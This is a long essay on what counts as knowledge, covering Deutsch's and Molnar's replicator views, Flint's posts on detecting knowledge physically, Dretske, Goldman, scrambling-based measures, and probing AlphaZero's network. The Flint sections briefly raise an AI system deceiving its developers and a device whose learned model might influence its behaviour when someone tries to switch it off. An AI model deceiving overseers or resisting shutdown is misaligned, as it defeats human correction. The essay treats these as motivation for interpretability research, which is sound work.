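A real example is Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas, which biologists largely ignored until 1900. Popper would call the paper knowledge throughout. A supporter of the causal-influence definition could say that it became knowledge when people began to use it, which sounds odd, or could count the effects it would have had if someone had read it properly. The second option is more natural, but it would make the logarithms count as knowledge again.

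### From genes to ideas

Deutsch extends the account from genes to ideas in a 1994 essay, which Taking Children Seriously later published. He uses Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea that affects its holders' behaviour and can pass from one person to another. Like genes, memes vary, and some variants cause themselves to be passed on more often than others.

Memes differ from genes in two important ways. Nobody can copy an idea directly out of someone else's brain, so a learner has to reconstruct it from what other people say and do. The idea then has to compete with others in the learner's mind. People can consider an idea and reject it without acting on it, while natural selection can test a gene only by trying it out. A meme therefore goes through selection twice, first to reach a new person and then to get that person to act on it.

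Molnar turns this into a "replicator theory of knowledge". A replicator is anything that helps cause its own copying. The theory adds to the persistence definition that knowledge must be a replicator, while most variants of it are not. A good joke is an example, because people repeat it and most changes to the wording would spoil it.

Molnar then drops all three parts of the traditional definition. Justification is not required because natural selection, a quirk of human psychology and a computer program can all produce such information, and they share no method of justification. Belief is not required because a retrovirus has the right sort of information in its RNA, and few people would say that the virus believes it. Truth is not required, at least as an all-or-nothing condition, because how accurately information reflects its surroundings is always a matter of degree. Molnar accepts that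 songs, myths and even misogyny then count as knowledge, since ideas can spread without being right or good.

### A vaccine and a false theory

Everyone would want to count a working recipe for a vaccine as knowledge. In 1796 Edward Jenner took matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore and put it into cuts on the arm of an eight-year-old boy. He later exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy did not catch it. Other doctors copied the procedure because it worked. Most variants, such as using matter from some other disease, would not have worked and would not have lasted. Jenner also believed, correctly and with some evidence, that the procedure protected people, so he had knowledge under the traditional definition too.

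The recipe didn't depend on a correct theory. Nobody in 1796 knew what a virus was, and Jenner wrongly thought the protection lasted for life.

But vaccination worked so well that by 1980 smallpox no longer existed in the wild, and countries had been giving up routine vaccination. That success removed the main reason for keeping the recipe, which now survives largely because governments want vaccine in case the disease returns. If they lost interest, the recipe would still describe how to prevent smallpox. So the recipe's effectiveness is different from its tendency to persist, even though for nearly two centuries the first explained the second.

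Newton's mechanics is a harder case because it is false. Newton takes the momentum of a body to be its mass times its velocity. According to Einstein's special relativity, that figure is too low, at everyday speeds by a fraction of about

$$\frac{v^2}{2c^2}$$

where $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. For an airliner this is less than one part in a trillion. The traditional definition implies that nobody has ever known Newton's laws to be exactly true, although an engineer can know that they are accurate enough for an airliner. For Deutsch, the theory itself is knowledge. He points out that physicists have kept changing its language, its notation and even its concepts since Newton wrote it down in Latin, and he says that what has lasted is the "deep truth" it contains.

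Popper's word for this is verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. Molnar relies on it too, in holding that Newton's theory is close to the truth, Einstein's is closer, and neither is completely true. The idea is appealing but hard to make precise. Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, B has all of A's false ones, and either A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false one that A lacks. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that, by this definition, a false theory is never closer to the truth than another theory.

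The proof uses the fact that Newton's theory is false and so implies some falsehood $f$. Suppose that it also implies a truth $t$ that an older theory does not. Then it implies "$t$ and $f$", which is false. By Popper's definition, Newton's theory is closer to the truth only if the older theory shares all its false consequences. The older theory must then imply "$t$ and $f$" too, and therefore $t$, which contradicts the supposition. The only other way for Newton's theory to be closer to the truth is for the older theory to imply some falsehood $g$ that Newton's does not. The older theory then also implies "either $f$ is false or $g$ is true", which is true because $f$ is false. Popper's definition requires Newton's theory to share this true consequence, which together with $f$ implies $g$, so Newton's theory implies $g$ after all.

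Philosophers have since proposed other measures and have not agreed on one, but theories can still be compared on a particular question. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 574 arcseconds a century relative to the stars, and Newton's theory accounts for all but 43 of them. Newton's theory is nearly right about this motion, and Einstein's is closer still. But anyone who defends Newton's mechanics as knowledge because it is nearly right is again making knowledge depend on truth, though as a matter of degree. Molnar also can't make a high degree of truth a general requirement, because it would exclude the myths that the replicator theory is supposed to include.

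### A superstition that spreads

People have believed for more than two thousand years in the evil eye, an envious look that can supposedly make a child ill. In parts of the Mediterranean, parents still pin blue glass beads to their babies' clothes as protection. Believers credit the bead if the child stays well, and conclude that the look was too strong if the child falls ill. The belief causes people to warn their own children about the evil eye, so it seems to count as knowledge under the persistence definition. This is the most obvious reason to think the definition is too broad.

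One reply is that knowledge has to survive criticism, which Deutsch mentions in the persistence definition, and that belief in the evil eye has mostly avoided criticism. Whether this gives truth a role in the definition depends on what counts as criticism. For Popper, criticism is a search for error, guided by the idea of a description that fits the facts. Truth is then the standard that critics apply, although a false idea can survive criticism for a long time, as Newton's mechanics did. But genes don't undergo this kind of criticism, so a definition meant for both genes and ideas can't require it. If criticism means any pressure that might eliminate an idea, including boredom, then truth has no role in the definition and belief in the evil eye counts as knowledge.

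Deutsch's essay offers a better reply, which starts from two ways that ideas spread. "Rational memes" spread because people who think about them critically find them useful. "Anti-rational memes" spread by disabling people's ability to criticise them, for instance by making anyone who departs from them feel guilty or afraid. Deutsch argues that the ideas that can survive criticism from many unpredictable directions will be true ones, provided that they are also useful and deep. People have plenty of false preferences, but these differ from person to person and change over time, whereas a truth can serve people who want quite different things. For example, people who know that a fruit is poisonous can avoid it, feed it to their enemies or look for medical uses of small doses.

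Deutsch predicts that the ideas that last in a society that criticises them will be true, but he doesn't make truth part of the definition of knowledge. The prediction could be wrong. Newspaper horoscopes, for example, have done well in countries where anyone is free to criticise them. Deutsch could plausibly reply that horoscopes disable criticism by being vague, but he would need evidence of this other than the fact that horoscopes are false. Otherwise he could dismiss any false idea that lasted in the same way, and no counterexample could count against his theory.

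The distinction also doesn't exclude superstitions, because Deutsch thinks that both kinds of meme contain knowledge. He imagines a hobgoblin so well designed that children who fear it grow up to frighten their own children with it. The children's belief is false, but the story works only because it fits real weaknesses of the human mind, and to last for many generations it must contain knowledge of those weaknesses that is "true and deep". By the same reasoning, belief in the evil eye contains knowledge of what worries parents, though not of what makes children ill.

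Molnar treats a Norse myth similarly. In the myth, the constellations keep their shape because the stars are sparks fixed to the inside of a dead frost giant's skull. A bear's skull would explain this equally well, so the myth contains next to nothing about astronomy. Molnar suggests it contains more about what mattered to a warrior people in a cold climate.

So this reply also depends on truth, in this case truth about the audience. It is the most convincing of the replies because it explains how a false idea can be so well adapted, but it also makes the claim much less striking. Like LINE-1, the idea of the evil eye contains know-how for getting itself copied, and an anthropologist who learns something about parents from it supplies much of the interpretation.

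### A secret that does not spread

From the early seventeenth century the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, delivered babies with forceps that nobody else had. They are said to have brought the instrument in a large box and to have blindfolded the mother. The design was true, useful and well tested, but it made them money only as long as their rivals didn't have it, so they kept it secret for about a hundred years. Defining knowledge as information that causes itself to be copied therefore seems too narrow, because it would exclude the design.

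Deutsch's wording handles this case fairly easily, because it requires information to keep itself in existence but doesn't require many copies. The forceps were profitable, so the family guarded the design and taught it to the next generation. They would have had no reason to do either if the design hadn't worked. The design also satisfies Molnar's version, though only just, because there was a little copying within the family. A secret that its inventor took to the grave would satisfy Deutsch's version while the inventor lived, but would fail Molnar's.

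The secret is a stronger objection to another of Molnar's claims, that the only measure of a piece of knowledge's success is how well it spreads compared with its rivals. By that measure, belief in the evil eye was far more successful in 1650 than knowledge of the forceps, even though a woman in a difficult labour would have had good reason to prefer the forceps.

Bruce Nielson, who presents a podcast on Popper and Deutsch, also uses trade secrets, but to argue against Deutsch's further claim that knowledge has only two sources, biological evolution and human minds. In *Knowledge vs. Simul-Knowledge*, he lists them with the immune system and animal learning as information that does cause itself to remain. An earlier episode, *Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?*, adds machine learning. Trade secrets are a strange example, since human minds produce them, but the general point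 is sound. The persistence definition doesn't restrict where information comes from, so it can't exclude a trained network on the ground that neither evolution nor a person wrote its weights.

Everyday memories are a stronger objection to the persistence definition than the secret is. A man knows he had porridge for breakfast yesterday. In a week he will have forgotten it, and nothing about the information tends to prevent that. The persistence definition therefore excludes it, along with most of what people know about their own lives. The causal-influence definition includes it, as it does the shopping list.

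### Has the subject changed?

A traditional epistemologist may feel that all this is beside the point. In ordinary English, nobody can know that the evil eye makes children ill, because it doesn't. Someone who calls this superstition knowledge is using the word in a different sense, which avoids Gettier's problem without solving it. Information may well be involved in knowledge, and Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, calls it necessary. But saying that a knower needs information is different from saying that the information is itself knowledge.

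Popper partly agrees. He says "knowledge" has two senses, and that whether he is entitled to use the word for unread logarithms is "of no interest". His sense has some basis in ordinary usage, since examiners certify that a thesis is a contribution to knowledge without reporting on the candidate's state of mind. He also makes a bolder claim, that the traditional theory is irrelevant to science. He points out that scientists can try to understand a theory, think of alternatives, propose tests and criticise their own latest solutions without believing the theory, and can criticise it without doubting it. That seems right about much research, but it goes too far as a claim about all of science, because a scientist who relies on a colleague's measurement normally has to judge whether the colleague knows what the result was.

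Molnar argues that the newer concept is more useful. It gives a single explanation of why genes, jokes and theories last, and connects scientific progress with explanations whose details are hard to change without spoiling them. These are advantages for someone who wants to explain how information accumulates and what it does.

The older concept is still useful. Edward Craig argued in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) that people need a concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. A parent who asks whether the doctor knows that a vaccine is safe wants the truth from someone in a position to tell it, and learning that the doctor's opinion spreads well would not help. Someone who asks a language model a question also needs the truth, and the model's weights may store popular falsehoods as well as facts. A definition of knowledge that serves this purpose has to require truth, whether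 or not it also requires belief.

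## Rocks, cameras and maps: telling knowledge from mere information

People usually find out what someone knows by asking, which is unreliable if that person may be lying and impossible with an object such as a rock. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the independent researcher Alex Flint looked for a way to tell what a thing knows from its physical state alone. The practical worry was that an AI system might deceive its developers, so nobody could rely on its answers.

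Flint imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Somebody points to one region and says that knowledge is accumulating there. A good definition would specify the physical facts that make this claim true or false. It can't take "agent" or "computer" as a basic concept, because neither is basic in physics. It should also attribute knowledge to anything that steers the future towards a goal. In the series of posts that followed, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Flint tried four definitions and rejected them all.

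### Four definitions that failed

The simplest idea is that a region accumulates knowledge if it comes to look more like its surroundings, as a chart does when a sailor draws in one bay after another. But a navigator could also steer by the same chart stored in a computer as ones and zeros, even though nothing in the memory chips is shaped like a coast.

Flint's next candidate was mutual information, which doesn't depend on shape. For two things $X$ and $Y$ it is

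$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H$ is again uncertainty in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out a thing's state, and $H(X,Y)$ is the uncertainty about the two together. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes in a row. Finding it takes three questions. If a computer's memory shows which half of the row the ball is in, only two questions remain, so the memory and the ball have one bit of mutual information. The calculation needs probabilities, so one snapshot of the container is not enough. Flint imagines setting it up many times with an object in different places, and letting a computer with a camera find the object each time. By the end of the search, the state of the memory varies with the object's position.

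The computer's metal case also has mutual information with the object, because light from the object strikes the case as well as the camera, and each photon may disturb an electron. Similarly, Flint argues, a rock orbiting the Earth acquires enormous mutual information with human affairs. One can doubt the amount, because the rock's own heat also moves its electrons, and if nobody knows how, their positions may carry very little information about anything in particular. An exposed photographic film left undeveloped in a drawer is a clearer example. It has plenty of mutual information with the scene in front of the camera, but few people would say that it knows what was there.

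The commenter duck_master accepted that the rock has knowledge. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and duck_master answered that a thing can still lack knowledge of a particular fact if nothing connects it to that fact. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help with Flint's problem. Flint would be only mildly worried to find that a robot vacuum cleaner had stored some videos of people, but much more worried to find that it had worked out a theory of human psychology from them.

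The third definition counts only information in digital storage. More exactly, it must be possible to sort a thing's detailed physical states into groups so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. A computer's memory cell, for example, holds a 1 or a 0 regardless of exactly how its electrons are arranged, and the computer's next step depends only on the ones and zeros. The letters of DNA also qualify, but the scattered traces in a rock do not.

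A camera that records everything and never acts is a counterexample to this definition. Suppose one robot vacuum cleaner keeps all its video, while another uses the same video to work out when the household goes to bed and then deletes the recordings. The second is better prepared to act on people's habits, but it has less mutual information with the house. Calculation can never add mutual information, because whatever a machine derives from its recordings was already implicit in them. By this definition, learning from data looks like a loss of knowledge. Training a chess network would look like a loss too, since its weights take up far less room than the positions it was trained on.

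Flint's last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, defines knowledge by its effect on action. His example has two go-karts, each driven by a computer. One uses a camera to plan its turns, and the other drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on. As each kart enters a right-hand bend, we freeze the world and swap in a left-hand bend. The first kart now does worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start, because it has already committed to turning right. The second does as well as before. Flint proposes to measure a system's accumulated knowledge by this kind of loss, over many environments similar to the original. Adding a data recorder to the second kart doesn't change how it drives, so the recordings don't add to its measured knowledge.

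The test detects the first kart's knowledge of this particular bend, but not its knowledge of how to take bends in general, which is as useful after the swap as before. To detect this general knowledge, one would have to change something the kart had always relied on, such as the grip of its tyres. This limitation matters for trained programs. A chess program that looks only at the current position would lose nothing if someone moved it from one game into another, however much it had learned in training.

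Flint gave up the definition for a different reason. In Flint's example, a ship's crew are charting a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone has used the chart. No action depended on the chart, so by that definition there was no knowledge, even though anyone aboard could have watched the crew draw it accurately.

### Was the sunken chart only information?

A commenter called Pattern saw no problem here, because the ship "was acquiring information", and if someone acquires information and then dies, knowledge may well be lost. Flint replied that the ship must have had knowledge for any to be lost, and if knowledge requires action, a ship heading unawares for a fatal storm never had any. Flint was also thinking of the vacuum cleaner, since if it understands human psychology, its owner would want to find that out before it acts.

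Pattern's answer agrees with a strict reading of the causal-influence definition, on which the chart wasn't knowledge because it changed nothing. But then whether a crew has knowledge on Monday depends on the weather on Thursday. Suppose two crews finish identical charts on the same day, and later one reaches port and the other drowns. On this reading, only the first crew knew where the reefs were on the day they finished, which is hard to believe. A supporter of the definition can avoid this conclusion by counting the effects that the chart would have had, as with Mendel's neglected paper on peas.

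But by that standard, the camera could have knowledge too. One reader of Flint's post pointed out that someone could retrieve the go-kart's data recorder just as easily as board the ship, so either both contain knowledge or neither does. On this view, they differ only in how much calculation is left to do. A navigator can read a course off the chart, whereas anyone with the kart's recordings must first work out the shape of the track. (Researchers keep their probes small for the same reason.) However, simplicity alone isn't enough. When duck_master suggested that information is ready for use if it is represented simply, Flint gave the example of notches in wood that record the Moon's path over many nights. The notches are very simple, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics lets its reader do far more, even as a computer file, presumably because it also applies to things nobody has recorded.

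The most satisfactory reply makes knowledge relative to a reader. A commenter proposed that a sheet of parchment contains knowledge of a coast, for a given navigator, to the extent that the navigator can adapt to the coast by looking at the parchment instead of the coast. Ten thousand hours of video from passing ships would contain less knowledge for the navigator, who can't steer by the video while still watching it. The crew's chart therefore contained knowledge for them until the ship sank, and for nobody afterwards.

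The proposal gives up Flint's aim of doing without agents. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, doubted that the aim was achievable, thinking that particles represent something only within a frame of interpretation and that which facts matter depends on the goal. Flint asked whether this meant there was no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode. There surely is a difference, but Flint's description of it still refers to agents, namely the species that might decode the artefact.

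### What the older causal accounts require

Philosophers had defined knowledge in causal terms long before this. Under Goldman's 1967 causal theory, a person knows an empirical fact if and only if the fact is causally connected, in an "appropriate" way, with the person's belief in it. Smith, the job applicant in Gettier's example, therefore lacks knowledge, because the coins in his own pocket played no part in causing his belief.

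The causal connection between a fact and a belief can be long. When a geologist sees solidified lava and infers that a mountain erupted centuries ago, the eruption is one of the causes of that belief. If someone had cleared that lava away and someone else had later decorated the hillside with lava from another place, the geologist would still be right about the eruption but wouldn't know about it. The fact doesn't have to come before the belief. If a friend says on Sunday that she will go into town on Monday, her intention causes both the trip and the listener's belief about it, and Goldman allowed that this belief can be knowledge. He kept the traditional definition for non-empirical truths, such as those of mathematics, which don't seem to cause anything.

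Goldman later abandoned the theory. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) describes a man, Henry, who drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look the same from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. The barn causes his belief, but he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake, so his belief does not track the fact in the sense used here. For that reason, most people hesitate to say that he knows. Goldman therefore replaced the causal connection with a requirement that the process behind the belief be reliable, which includes being able to tell the real thing from relevant alternatives.

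Dretske built tracking into the idea of information itself. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises his book of 1981, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Dretske insists on certainty because information has to survive being passed on. If each message in a chain made the one before it 91 per cent probable, the last might make the original fact less than 90 per cent probable, and the information would have disappeared without any single link losing it. The gauge's spring could always break, of course. Dretske treats such possibilities as part of a fixed background,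 and admits that what belongs in the background is partly a practical matter.

Dretske defines knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes you believe he has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been at the door, you don't know it, even though you are right. The same knocks may frighten a fly, but any knocks that loud would have done so, so the information didn't frighten it. This distinction is also a useful check on the causal-influence definition, because the noise has many effects that the information does not.

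The signal that produces the belief has to track the fact, but other things that might have produced the belief don't have to. Dretske's example is a gullible man who would believe anyone who told him there were three elephants in your backyard. If he sees them there himself, he still knows they are there.

Both accounts therefore concern how a belief is connected to the fact, while the causal-influence definition concerns what happens next. The bumping go-kart's data recorder is a case of tracking without use, because its contents depend on the track but the kart would drive the same way if they were blank. Some maps are cases of use without tracking. Until 2012, many maps and Google Earth showed Sandy Island in the Coral Sea, between Australia and New Caledonia. That November, scientists on an Australian research ship noticed that their sources disagreed about it, went to look, and found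 water more than 1,300 metres deep. The marks on the map changed the ship's route, but they didn't depend on there being an island.

The island on the map is knowledge by the causal-influence definition, at least if false information counts as information. Dretske says it doesn't, any more than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He says a map can be wrong because map-makers gave blue ink the function of carrying information about water, and a particular patch of ink can fail to carry it. He wouldn't count the kart's recorder as a knower either, because it has no beliefs. He says that a computer which only passed along the information it received would be a "sophisticated transducer", and that recognising an apple as an apple means throwing away information about its size, colour and position. This explains why Flint's third definition went wrong.

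### Scrambling the connection

Flint's trick with the bends closely resembles a proposal from physics. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose that a system's information about its environment is meaningful, or "semantic", if the system needs it to keep existing.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from the mutual information between a system $X$ and its environment $Y$, then remove it by giving each system a state that systems of its kind do have, chosen without regard to its own surroundings. This replaces the joint distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$ with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, which has no mutual information. They then let the scrambled and unscrambled systems follow the same laws until some later time $\tau$ and compare how well the systems have lasted.

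If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year. A hurricane needs heat to flow from a warm sea to cool air, but if we move it to another patch of warm sea under cool air, it will be in much the same condition an hour later. But if we swap birds between forests after they have hidden food for the winter, they can't find their stores, and more of them die over the next year.

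The authors call a system's degree of existence its viability, and measure it by how low its entropy is at time $\tau$. Their reason is that very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, the atoms of the bacterium *E. coli* can be arranged in about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ times as many ways as would make a living *E. coli*, so a system whose state is very uncertain is almost certainly dead. The loss in viability from scrambling everything is

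$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat{p}_{X_\tau}) = H(\hat{p}_{X_\tau}) - H(p_{X_\tau})$$

where $p_{X_\tau}$ is the distribution of the system's final states if we leave it alone, and $\hat{p}_{X_\tau}$ is the distribution after scrambling.

This gives the value of the information but doesn't show which part was valuable. A system might have 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment, of which one bit encodes where the food is and the other thousand don't affect viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble selectively, blurring some distinctions between states of the environment and keeping others. They look for the version that keeps the least mutual information without changing viability. The amount it keeps is the meaningful information.

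In their simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is. This knowledge takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step of itself, so it doesn't matter which of the three middle places has the food, and only about 1.37 of those bits are meaningful.

Information can also do harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. Here $\Delta V$ is negative, and they treat this as the system misrepresenting the world. That seems doubtful, since the sensor may be accurate and the fault may lie in the bacterium's response. Survival shows whether a system uses its information well, which is different from whether the information is true.

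The measure resembles Deutsch's persistence definition, but it requires the system to last, whereas Deutsch requires the information itself to last. A bird may forget where it hid food as soon as it has retrieved it. The memory helped keep the bird alive but did nothing to preserve itself, so it is meaningful information for Kolchinsky and Wolpert but not knowledge for Deutsch.

Their measure also accounts for the sunken chart better than Flint's last definition did, because it applies to a whole population of systems. If every ship in the population is certain to sink, scrambling the charts changes nothing, so the charts are worthless. If the population is all survey ships, most of which come home and sail again, scrambling the charts will make crews hit more reefs. The measure doesn't determine which population the doomed ship belongs to, so someone still has to decide that.

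### A toy example

Suppose a forager has to choose between two caves. (This is an invented example, much simpler than a real animal.) Food is equally likely to be in either, the forager has time to search only one, and it starves if it picks the wrong one. It has a one-bit memory of where the food lies, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The mutual information between the memory and the food is

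$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

The forager also has a perfect record of whether the wall beside it is red or blue, which has nothing to do with the food. The two colors are equally likely, so this record carries 1 bit of information, more than three times as much.

If we shuffle the memories of food among a large number of these foragers, each memory is right only half the time, and the survival rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent. To apply the formula, we can assume that a living forager has one possible state and a dead one has 1,024 equally likely states, which take ten bits to specify. The final entropy is then about 2.7 bits with the original memories and 6 bits with the shuffled ones, so $\Delta V$ is about 3.3 bits. Shuffling the records of wall colour changes neither the survival rate nor the final entropy, so only 0.28 of the forager's 1.28 bits of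 information about its surroundings are meaningful.

### From survival to any effect

Some information matters a great deal without keeping anyone alive. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, gives the example of the Buddha. If something had scrambled his early inspirations, he might have lived just as long as an ordinary prince, with just as many descendants, but the world 2,500 years later would be very different. Bartlett also mentions neural networks, which may carry meaningful information without having any such connection to survival. He therefore keeps the scrambling and drops viability. Instead, he compares the whole range of possible futures with and without the scrambling:

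$$\chi = \frac{D_{JS}(p \,\|\, \hat{p})}{\Omega}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the system's state at time $\tau$ without scrambling, $\hat{p}$ is the distribution with scrambling, and $\Omega$ is the number of bits scrambled. $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they have no possible outcome in common.

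This measure roughly quantifies the causal-influence definition, and it is just as broad. Queen Victoria's mutation would score highly on it. In the toy example, if we consider only life and death as outcomes, the divergence from shuffling the food memories is about 0.07 bits. Dividing by 0.28 gives a leverage of about 0.26, while the record of wall colour has a leverage of zero.

We get that zero only if we leave the record and the wall out of the final state, but they are part of the future too. Without shuffling, they will still match at time $\tau$, and after shuffling they will match only half the time. If we include them, the divergence is about 0.31 bits for 1 bit scrambled, so the useless record scores higher than the memory that keeps the forager alive. Bartlett lets whoever does the calculation choose the timescale and what to scramble. As this example shows, they must also choose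 which differences in the future count, since otherwise every durable record will seem to have effects merely by continuing to exist.

### A program with nothing at stake

For a bird, one can argue that nature has made the choice. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist picks the viability function in their framework, but they think this is less arbitrary than picking a goal, because almost any goal requires staying in existence. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), including Kolchinsky, go further and say that viability emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment. They cite computer models of foragers in which viability is the expected lifetime, and noise in a forager's senses shortens its life only above a threshold. Counting death as the outcome hardly seems arbitrary there.

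Stockfish doesn't need to win a game to continue existing. Scrambling the connection between the board and the network's activations would ruin its play, but the computer would be just as orderly at the end of the game. So by the survival test, nothing Stockfish stores about the position is meaningful. The result might be different over several years, because people stop copying chess programs that lose. But then the program's survival depends on what its users want, and users who wanted an easy opponent would keep a different program.

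So somebody has to choose the outcome, and there are several reasonable options. The obvious one is the program's move, which researchers usually look at when they intervene on a chess network. Another is the result of the game. These can disagree, because information that decides between two equally good moves affects the move but not the result.

Because we have to choose an outcome, "Stockfish uses this information" is an incomplete claim until someone says what for, over what period and in which positions. Once we have chosen the move as the outcome, whether scrambling a given state changes the move is a question of fact, and the program's designers can be as wrong about it as anyone else.

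Negative results are incomplete in the same way. A network may have information that never reaches its output, or that reaches it only in situations nobody has tested. If scrambling a vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology makes no difference to how it cleans the carpet, that shows only that the model isn't used for cleaning carpets. Flint would still want to know whether the model affects what the vacuum cleaner does when someone tries to switch it off.

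## AlphaZero: chess knowledge gained from self-play

AlphaZero, a program that the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by self-play, without human games or human advice about strategy. Whatever it learned about strategy must therefore be in the weights of its network. In a match of 1,000 games against the 2016 chess engine Stockfish 8, it won 155 and lost 6. Researchers at DeepMind have made two large attempts to find out what it learned.

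### Where four programs keep their chess

Chess information is easiest to find in an endgame table, which lists every position with a small number of pieces, currently up to seven, and gives the result if both sides play perfectly. A computer builds the table backwards from all the possible checkmates, finding every position from which a player can force one, until no more results change. The seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions but don't help a program play positions with eight pieces. To choose a move, the program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks the move with the best result. If someone changed one entry from a win to a draw, the program's play could change only in the few positions that lead to that entry.

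Deep Blue also had endgame tables, but in most positions it relied on search and an evaluation function. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no pawns, and added up their values, which IBM's team had set mostly by hand. Changing one of these values would have much wider effects than changing a table entry. Lowering the rook's value, for example, would change how Deep Blue judged millions of positions that nobody has ever looked at.

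Stockfish worked in much the same way until 2020. Its programmers had written separate terms for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, threats, king safety and other factors. That year they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and they later deleted the handwritten terms. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes the network as using tens of thousands of features chosen by people, with weights set by training.

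AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations, and two outputs: a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It analyses about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish 8 in their match. Its designers chose, among other things, to give the network the board as a stack of eight-by-eight grids and to run 800 search simulations before each move in training, but none of their choices implies that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Stockfish 8 had a file that gave the queen's value, whereas no single number in AlphaZero's network does.

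### Human concepts inside the network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first studies of what a chess network has learned. It used probes to look for human concepts in the network. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was a co-author.

They needed concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. Stockfish 8 supplied many of them, because its handwritten evaluation gives separate scores for material, mobility, threats and the rest. The researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. They then calculated the concepts for positions from 100,000 games between people and recorded AlphaZero's activations on the same positions. For a concept with value $c_n$ in position $n$, where the activations are $z_n$, they trained a probe by choosing the weights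 $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises a probe for drawing on many activations, which keeps it simple. For yes-or-no concepts, they used a version that outputs a probability. They tested the probes on 30,000 other positions, and trained a separate one for every concept, layer and stage of training they examined. This showed when in training a concept appeared and where in the network.

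For many concepts, probe accuracy was low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose sharply soon afterwards. Accuracy usually rose through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. After 64,000 steps, a probe of the tenth layer could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score. Probes of the raw board or of an untrained network did much worse on most concepts, so training had made a difference. For one concept, whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, accuracy kept rising through the later layers, so the network apparently computes some of the opponent's possible moves before any search begins.

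In the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate of who would win from the number of each kind of piece alone. The relative piece values that gave the best predictions approached those in beginners' books after about 128,000 training steps. Before seeing these results, Kramnik compared games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of what pieces were worth, while the one from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp. The later version won all 100 of their games.

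AlphaZero developed something close to many human concepts without seeing a human game, but the match was imperfect, and for some concepts it got worse towards the end of the network. Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalances in material were easiest to predict from an early layer and much harder to predict from later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Their methods detected human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. Because the later layers are closer to the choice of move, human concepts may be worst at describing the part of the network that matters most for its play.

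A low score doesn't always mean the network lacks the concept. The information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or the network may weigh threats differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 positions in which a probe most overestimated White's score, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Often the players were halfway through exchanging queens. Stockfish searches such exchanges to the end, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for the next capture, while AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one.

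A high score doesn't prove that the network uses the concept either. McGrath and colleagues note that their probes measure correlation, so the network may contain something else that usually accompanies the concept. Changing the board to test one concept can also change another. If a queen shields its king from a rook, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. The researchers suggest changing the activations directly but didn't do so themselves. Later experiments on Leela used this method.

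The network's calculations, like those of Flint's vacuum cleaner, can't add information, but the researchers suggest they can make it easier to extract. A beginner and a grandmaster can look at the same board, but only the grandmaster sees at once that the king is unsafe. The probes measure how much a reader that can only compute weighted sums can extract from each layer. This is close to the idea that a chart contains knowledge for a particular navigator.

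### Looking for ideas that people lack

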